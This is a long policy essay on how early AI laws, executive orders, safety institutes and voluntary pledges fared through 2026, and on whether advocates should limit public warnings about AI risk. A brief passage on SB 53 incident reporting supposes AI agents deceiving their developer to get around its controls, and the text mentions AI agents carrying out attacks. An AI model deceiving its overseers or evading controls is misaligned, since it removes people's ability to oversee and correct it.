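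How well an expiry date gets legislators to reconsider a law depends partly on what happens if they miss it. When a US farm law expires, price supports from 1949 can come back into force and drive up the price of milk, which neither party wants. Even with that threat, Congress extended the 2018 farm law three times between 2023 and 2025 because it could not agree on a full replacement.

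## What became of the first government responses to AI

The EU phased in the rules of its AI Act over three years, and California's law on the most powerful AI models requires yearly reviews of a few definitions, but neither law has an expiry date. Other early responses include an American executive order, two government testing institutes and several voluntary pledges. By December 2026, governments had already changed most of them.

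### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It borrowed the design from EU product-safety law, so a company's duties depended mainly on what its system was for. The proposal banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Companies would have to manage the risks of these systems, keep records, and show that the systems met the requirements before selling them.

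This design suits a system with one purpose much better than a model that can write code, give medical advice and draft emails. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected late in 2023, partly to protect European developers, but the final Act kept binding rules. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure computing power. The Commission can change that figure without a new law.

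Lawmakers therefore corrected the proposal by adding a chapter before they adopted it, and left the high-risk rules in place. Political scientists call this *layering*. It is easier than starting again because nobody has to give up what they have negotiated. The 2021 proposal was mostly about product safety and discrimination, so only the added chapter is plausibly a response to warnings of catastrophe.

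### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were the oldest part of the Act and the hardest to put into effect. They were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, but the standards were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

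The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

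The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the deadline for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the one for AI in products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They need only take measures to support this, without guaranteeing any particular level. The regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component" to leave out systems that serve only convenience or efficiency, so fewer products count as high-risk, and it moves AI in machinery to the EU's separate law on machines.

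Other amendments make the Act stricter. They ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also widen the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to cover most systems that a company builds on its own model.

The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, while the original Act took more than three years. This is evidence that a government can change its first AI law. But legislators mostly changed dates and details, and kept the risk categories from 2021. They also acted before the high-risk rules had applied to anyone, so they knew that companies would struggle to comply in time but not whether the rules would prevent harm.

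The rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added last, began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the duties in the original design do not yet apply.

### An executive order and its temporary number

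President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological data.

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and its own figures applied only until the Secretary set those conditions. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

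The figure of 10²⁶ remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already put it in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and used it again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the same figure for New York's law, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use it too. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 starts from 10²⁵, and a new Secretary of AI would adjust the number every year.

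| Measure | Operations used in training | What a developer above the threshold must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish reports on models and report critical incidents, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
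| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Disclose, plan for severe risks, accept outside verification | Pending in the House |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Stop development until a new department has written safety rules | Pending in both chambers |

The European threshold is one-tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but would not be a "frontier model" in California.

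The effect of a fixed threshold also changes as technology improves, which political scientists call *drift*. Suppose developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. After about three years and four months, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵. California's duties would no longer apply to it, although it would be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, companies that keep spending more on training would push other models above the threshold.

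The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order, but companies' participation is voluntary. The new order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials are to use classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones qualify, instead of counting the computing operations used to train them.

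The White House shared an outline of the resulting framework with a few companies in August. In September, as LaCasse reported, more than two dozen advocates asked it to publish the details, and a nonprofit sued to obtain them. Although the administration has relied partly on companies' goodwill, it also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

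### The safety institutes under new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on crime and national security and to stop working on bias and freedom of speech.

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the job of testing models with companies' agreement and gained the job of guarding against foreign rules that might burden American firms.

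Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names but continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, these were successions rather than terminations. Even if the new leaders disliked the politics of AI safety, they had a use for people who could tell them whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

NIST's AI work survived, but its influence was limited. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release. But the agreements did not require it to publish its test results, and other leading companies had not signed similar ones. Trump's 2026 order then gave the classified testing to the National Security Agency and other security bodies. NIST was one of several agencies that would help design how companies disclose their models.

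Neither institute is established by statute, so a future government could close either one without asking legislators. Obernolte's bill would write the American institute into law, which would prevent the government from closing it that way and make its present name and duties harder to change.

### California's second attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. An early version would also have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their advice became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

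Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, rewrote a newer bill, SB 53, around the experts' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

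*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law archived in AGORA's collection of AI policies, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits, a shutdown capability or a new division.

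Much of what SB 53 requires was already industry practice. The legislature stated in the law that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but that not all were consistent or detailed enough. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

Some of the abandoned ideas came back in 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. In September he ordered officials to speed up the state's independent-oversight law, according to an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News. A shutdown requirement has not returned, although Representative Ted Lieu wants one in federal law.

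According to an analysis by the California Legislature, two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53. The two bills define artificial intelligence in nearly the same words. A vetoed bill can therefore leave behind much of what a law would have, including organised supporters and a text for others to revise.

### New York, Illinois and the spread of one text

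New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

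The final RAISE Act has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and the same revenue threshold for its heavier duties. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), also closely matches California's. But New York made some parts stricter. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state has created a new office to supervise them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits.

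The states that later copied California's law kept its basic definitions, and each added something stricter. New York, however, had to give up its ban on unsafe releases.

### Attempts to override state laws

The technology industry and the Trump administration prefer a single national standard to a set of state laws. Congress can *preempt* state laws, which means replacing them with a federal statute. A federal *ceiling* would bar states from demanding more than Congress does, while a federal *floor* would override only weaker state laws.

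The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers these efforts through the White House's March 2026 request for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

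Later proposals in Congress have been narrower. Obernolte and Trahan's long June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under Trahan's outline of 19 November, even in these areas federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed.

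Without a statute, the administration has had to rely on lawsuits, funding and persuasion. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the President nor an agency can cancel state laws. The pressure may still have had some effect. In Utah, a Republican's bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold passed a House committee unanimously but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

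In 2024 Colorado adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, then postponed its effective date. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notifying people, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled by then. Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the state might have rewritten it even without the lawsuits.

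### What happened to voluntary pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. They said the commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. SB 53 has since made some of these commitments binding on the largest developers, who may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

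The White House accord of September 2026 returns to the voluntary approach. The state laws still apply to any signatory they cover. The accord was about ten weeks old in early December, so its survival until then is little evidence that it will last.

### Which kinds of response have lasted

| Type | What happened by December 2026 | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 10²⁶ moved from a revoked order into state laws and federal bills | Easy to copy and to check in advance |
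| Institution | Both institutes survived with new names and priorities | Useful to governments with different aims |
| Statute | The EU delayed and amended its Act, and Colorado replaced its law, while SB 53 stayed and gained companion laws | Depends on how hard a law is to put into effect and who opposes it |
| Executive order | The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months, though some of its tasks returned | Change of government |
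| Voluntary pledge | California made parts of earlier pledges compulsory, and the 2026 accord is too new to judge | Matched what large companies already did |

Definitions have survived best, but they commit a government to the least. A numerical threshold is easy to copy into a bill and has no effect until someone attaches duties to it. The table also includes very few cases of each type. One revoked order is too little evidence to show how long executive orders on AI usually last, and Biden's might have stayed in force if the 2024 election had gone differently.

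### Testing the rival explanations

A change of government clearly explains why the 2023 order ended when it did. It explains the EU's Omnibus less well, because Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed to amend it. The change of party may have mattered in Britain, where Labour, seven months after taking office, renamed the institute the Conservatives had founded but did not abolish it.

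Industry preference explains part of the record. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a shorter pause for the high-risk rules and none for the models. American trade groups lost overwhelmingly on the ten-year moratorium, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after one of them had requested a veto. But the requirements that companies disliked most, such as California's shutdown capability and New York's ban on unsafe releases, did not survive. Companies seem to have been more successful at keeping duties out of laws than at getting rid of whole laws.

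AI companies disagree with some legislators less than the fight over preemption suggests. At a debate on 1 December, a Utah lawmaker, a privacy advocate and the head of an industry group agreed that AI needed more oversight but differed over how much of it should be federal (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies that already publish safety frameworks have little reason to fight a law that makes their competitors do the same.

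The computing threshold may last because it is useful. A company can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. California's legislature values this predictability, since SB 53 requires officials reviewing the definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Inertia could also keep the threshold in place. It has not yet been through a scheduled review in California, where the first is due by 1 January 2027.

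None of these cases clearly shows officials stuck with a measure they know is worse than an alternative. The EU comes closest, because it delayed its high-risk rules without redesigning them, after standards bodies and companies had already done much work on the existing design. But many European legislators still believe in that design, and postponing the rules does little to protect them from change.

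A few years is too short to show lock-in. The AI Act has been in force for 28 months and SB 53 for 11, while the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. By comparison, governments took 18 years to move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Because so little time has passed, the quick changes so far also do not show that later ones will be easy.

### What is most likely to become hard to change

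The definition of a reportable incident deserves more attention than the computing threshold. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Many smaller attacks that together did as much harm would not qualify. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic level.

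If nobody was hurt in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, California's SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Many people would want the government to hear about such an attack either way. Yet California's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. No official has to recommend changes to the definition of an incident, and New York has adopted much the same wording. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues, and a federal floor could correct the state definitions without each state having to amend its own.

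Europe's high-risk categories could also become fixed once companies and testing bodies have invested in assessments based on them. The EU can change them most easily during the delay until 2027 and 2028.

The greatest danger in the United States would be a federal ceiling. If Congress adopted weak national rules and barred states from going further, companies could defend those rules by blocking a single bill in the Senate, and states could no longer show that better rules work. The bar on state cigarette warnings has lasted this way since the 1960s. A federal floor would carry less risk because states could still fill gaps they found in the federal rules.

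## Whether limiting public warnings changes the outcome

If a frightened legislature might pass a bad law, one remedy is to frighten fewer people. Some of those who take AI risk seriously would therefore rather brief a few officials than warn everyone. Restraint can mean several things, though, and an argument for one kind often doesn't support another:

- *Silence* means telling nobody outside the field about a risk.
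- A *private briefing* tells officials or legislators but not the public.
- A *public warning without detail* tells everyone that a danger exists, but not how to bring it about. The one-sentence statement on extinction that AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023 was of this kind.
- *Full disclosure* adds the technical information, such as a method for getting a model to help design a pathogen.

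The strong reasons not to publish instructions for making a pathogen do not justify hiding the fact that a model might supply those instructions. For people who want governments to act on AI, the choice is usually between private briefings and public warnings without detail.

### The case for saying less

One fear is that warnings start a race. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed how true information can cause harm. *Types of information hazards* summarises his scheme. A *data hazard* comes from specifics such as a genetic sequence, and an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the specifics. An *attention hazard* comes merely from drawing attention to an idea, even one that people already "know".

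The best-documented example comes from terrorism. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small programme, which never produced a usable weapon.

Early warnings about AI may have had a similar effect. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, with helping the AI company DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and someone would probably have built these systems anyway. But those warnings did reach researchers and investors. The race they may have encouraged is already under way, so staying silent now cannot prevent it.

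Governments could still join the race to AGI or speed it up, and some members of Congress who take AGI seriously mainly want to reach it before China. A private briefing carries the same danger, because it presents the idea to the people who control the budgets.

A second fear is that warnings will divide the parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) note that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and they examine what can trigger a partisan split. Publicity can give politicians a reason to take sides, as some did over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. But members of both parties proposed new measures that same week, so publicity did not stop them from agreeing that something was wrong.

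Any warning that gets legislators to act, including a private one, could lead to hasty rules. Private warnings might even lead to worse drafting, because fewer outsiders would see the text and point out its mistakes. A separate concern is that people stop listening when the predicted harm is slow to arrive, and weather forecasters have collected some evidence on this.

All these arguments assume that the people who hold back can control whether the warning gets out. If someone else issues it anyway, holding back changes only who delivers it and how carefully. Suppose twenty people could each make a risk public, and each has a 95% chance of staying quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is about 36% (0.95²⁰). In practice they don't decide independently, because once one person speaks, the others have less reason to stay quiet.

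### The attempt to keep fission quiet

Nuclear physicists tested that assumption in 1939. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build such a bomb first.

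On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. In March, experiments in New York showed that it did. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish, but agreed to follow the majority. Within days they learned that Joliot's team had published the same finding in *Nature*, and Fermi then insisted that withholding made no sense.

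The group tried again that spring with the help of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued freely for about another year, although a few authors held papers back. By January 1940, a review article cited nearly a hundred papers on fission.

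In April 1939 the physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the newest work in nuclear physics. Open publication prompted this private alert, which is fair evidence that publishing technical results carried a real risk. It is much weaker evidence about general warnings, because Harteck was reading the journals and did not need newspapers to understand them.

Secrecy worked somewhat better once journals took part. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published on fission. The following month, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter suggesting a way to make bomb material from common uranium, and the letter was not published until 1946. But in June 1940 two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, an intermediate step in the same process.

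Szilard and Fermi also withheld results showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In 1941 a German team tested graphite that was not pure enough and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so the German project depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German army had also judged pure graphite too expensive.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. He concluded from their absence that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

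The physicists failed when they needed every competing team in several countries to agree, and did better when a few journal editors could hold back specific results. AI companies can also keep a dangerous technique to themselves, at least for a while. But nobody can hold back the general warning, because company heads, former employees and prize-winning scientists have already given it, and any of them can repeat it to a reporter.

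### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard's private alert to the government is a separate test. He wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, that urged the United States to begin work on a bomb (Nuclear Museum, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). The economist Alexander Sachs took it to President Roosevelt that October. Within days, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which recommended $6,000 for materials.

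Very little happened next. Szilard later wrote that no American experiment on a chain reaction was under way between June 1939 and April 1940. In February 1940 he sent a journal a paper on producing one with uranium and graphite. Einstein then wrote another letter, saying that the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested. The committee met again and asked Szilard to delay publication, and Columbia University received the $6,000 around the same time. The threat of publication seems to have drawn a response that the earlier private letter alone had not, though the money was already promised.

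The United States committed itself to a full effort only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Their work grew out of another private alert, a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote in March 1940. They estimated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of the right kind of uranium, whereas Einstein could say in his letter only that such a bomb was conceivable.

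The case shows that even a President's attention may lead only to a committee, and that officials respond more readily to an alert they can check. It also shows that a private warning can create an attention hazard. Szilard wanted to guard against a German bomb, but the alert helped start the project that built the first atomic bomb, while Germany never came close to building one. In 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without warning. But the letter asked the government to build something dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about briefings that ask a government to restrain others.

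### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Weather forecasters have the best data on false alarms because they issue thousands of warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with each area's *false-alarm ratio*, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more in an area where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

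Simmons and Sutter measured casualties but not what people thought when the siren sounded. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual false-alarm ratio in their county. The actual ratio also did not predict whether they reported taking shelter.

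Some later studies are less reassuring. Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found in 2015 that people misjudged the local false-alarm ratio, but fewer people took protective action where the ratio was higher. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn the same year, people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lower rates made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more, making people more willing to follow the advice and improving their decisions.

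Warnings about a new technology differ from weather warnings in ways that could make the loss of credibility either larger or smaller. A tornado warning expires within the hour, so everyone knows whether it came true, and sheltering takes little effort. A warning that AI might escape human control at some unknown date can never clearly be proved wrong, but acting on it could take a great deal of effort and money. People also hear dozens of tornado warnings and can learn how often they are right. Someone who issues a single forecast for a specific date has no such record to help preserve their credibility if it is wrong.

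Prevention also makes it harder to tell whether a warning was right. A warning about technology, unlike a tornado warning, can lead people to remove the danger. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, few systems failed, and many people concluded that the alarm had been a hoax.

### The backlash feared in 2023

In June 2023, soon after the statement on extinction, an AI governance researcher cautioned other advocates that their publicity might have been "too successful too soon". The researcher argued that if dangerous AI took more than ten years to arrive, the public would see mostly benefits and ordinary harms in the meantime. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, and politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. The researcher suggested being open about not knowing when dangerous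 AI would arrive, preparing for a backlash and working with people concerned about present harms, but did not call the warnings a mistake. Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly, so few people would feel misled.

A backlash came sooner than that. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people, the White House adviser David Sacks said the "doomer narratives" were wrong. By then Britain had replaced "safety" in its institute's name and the Trump administration had revoked the 2023 executive order. But AI agents carried out real attacks in 2026, and members of Congress proposed new rules within weeks of Coxon's warning.

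So far, the earlier alarm has not stopped legislators from listening to a later one. But evidence of harm revived their interest, and without it the lull might have lasted. The researcher's scenario also involved a gap of ten years or more, and only three have passed. The advice about uncertainty is good either way, because a warning with no date is harder to discredit and, if the road-salting experiment is a guide, people act more sensibly when they know the odds.

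### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a group campaigning to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has provided the fullest account of private briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), one of its advisers describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

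García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. One believed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom mostly handled constituency work. Several lawmakers welcomed hearing about AI's risks and said that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits.

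After briefing lawmakers, ControlAI asked each one to support a public statement that mentioned extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. One in three signed, though people in Parliament had advised that nobody would. The count is ControlAI's own, and there was no comparison group of similar lawmakers who had not been briefed. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting on AI risk are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

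*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit, and that recruitment sped up after there were 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues. By February 2026 there were more than 100. García Martínez also credits other causes, such as the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

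The pseudonymous forum writer lgonza and a co-author compared this record with eight other British campaigns in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). They counted 125 signatories by May 2026 and reported that 48.5% of previously uncommitted lawmakers signed after a meeting. They called ControlAI one of the fastest campaigns they had found. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

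The result of the comparison depends on what one counts. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster sat in the House of Commons, whereas the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year. Judged by legislation, the most successful campaign on the list was a public one, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which relied on mass letter-writing and obtained a binding climate law in three and a half years. However, it started with much wider acceptance of the problem.

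Parliament has taken up ControlAI's work. The Lords held two debates after it, and in March 2026 a supporter in the Commons proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza and the co-author wrote. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March and claimed credit for hearings in the Canadian Parliament. None of this shows an effect on policy yet.

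These results also do not support keeping warnings private. The meetings were private, but they were meant to produce a public statement. García Martínez brought newspaper articles and polls, and opened with the 2023 extinction statement because its signatories had an authority that a campaigner lacked. The briefings therefore relied on earlier publicity and produced more of it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, was the campaign's leading figure by July 2026.

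PauseAI UK, which organises protests, is a rough contrast. It got 63 politicians to sign an open letter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. That is about half of ControlAI's number, but the letter asked for something different, and some politicians may have signed both.

### Who gets into the room

If advocates gave up public warnings and relied on meetings, they would compete where companies are strongest. In British disclosures for the fifteen months to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI mostly sought out ordinary members rather than ministers, so the gap partly reflects its own choice.

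In the United States, money can buy access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that sought meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. All the members who would attend were donors, but the researchers randomly chose which offices to tell. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when their office knew. A poorly funded group that gives up publicity may therefore lose its only way to influence legislators without outspending others.

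### What legislators click on

Random assignment can separate the effect of a message from the interest of the people who agree to hear it, which campaigners' records cannot do. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office to receive an email that told a story, one that offered expert information, or a control that only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

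Researchers sent legislative offices emails containing either expert information about AI or a story, which might concern rivalry with China, or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. They counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The story about ethics did as well as the one about competition. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that this was true regardless of party, which counts against the fear that raising AI's harms must divide legislators.

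Offices responded more in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and in legislatures with longer sessions and more staff. Legislatures with shorter sessions and fewer staff most needed the information but were the least likely to open it, which is a drawback of relying on private alerts.

These percentages are relative. If 3% of control offices had clicked, for example, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than introducing a bill. The experiment shows that a story can attract a legislator's attention as well as expert evidence can. But every message was a private email about AI in general, so the experiment didn't test extinction warnings or compare private alerts with public ones.

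### Extinction or everyday harms

Voters and legislators may respond to different messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

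Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall but did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use everyday concerns to build public demand for regulation. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

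This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did raise concern. Respondents also only reported which messages they found compelling, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

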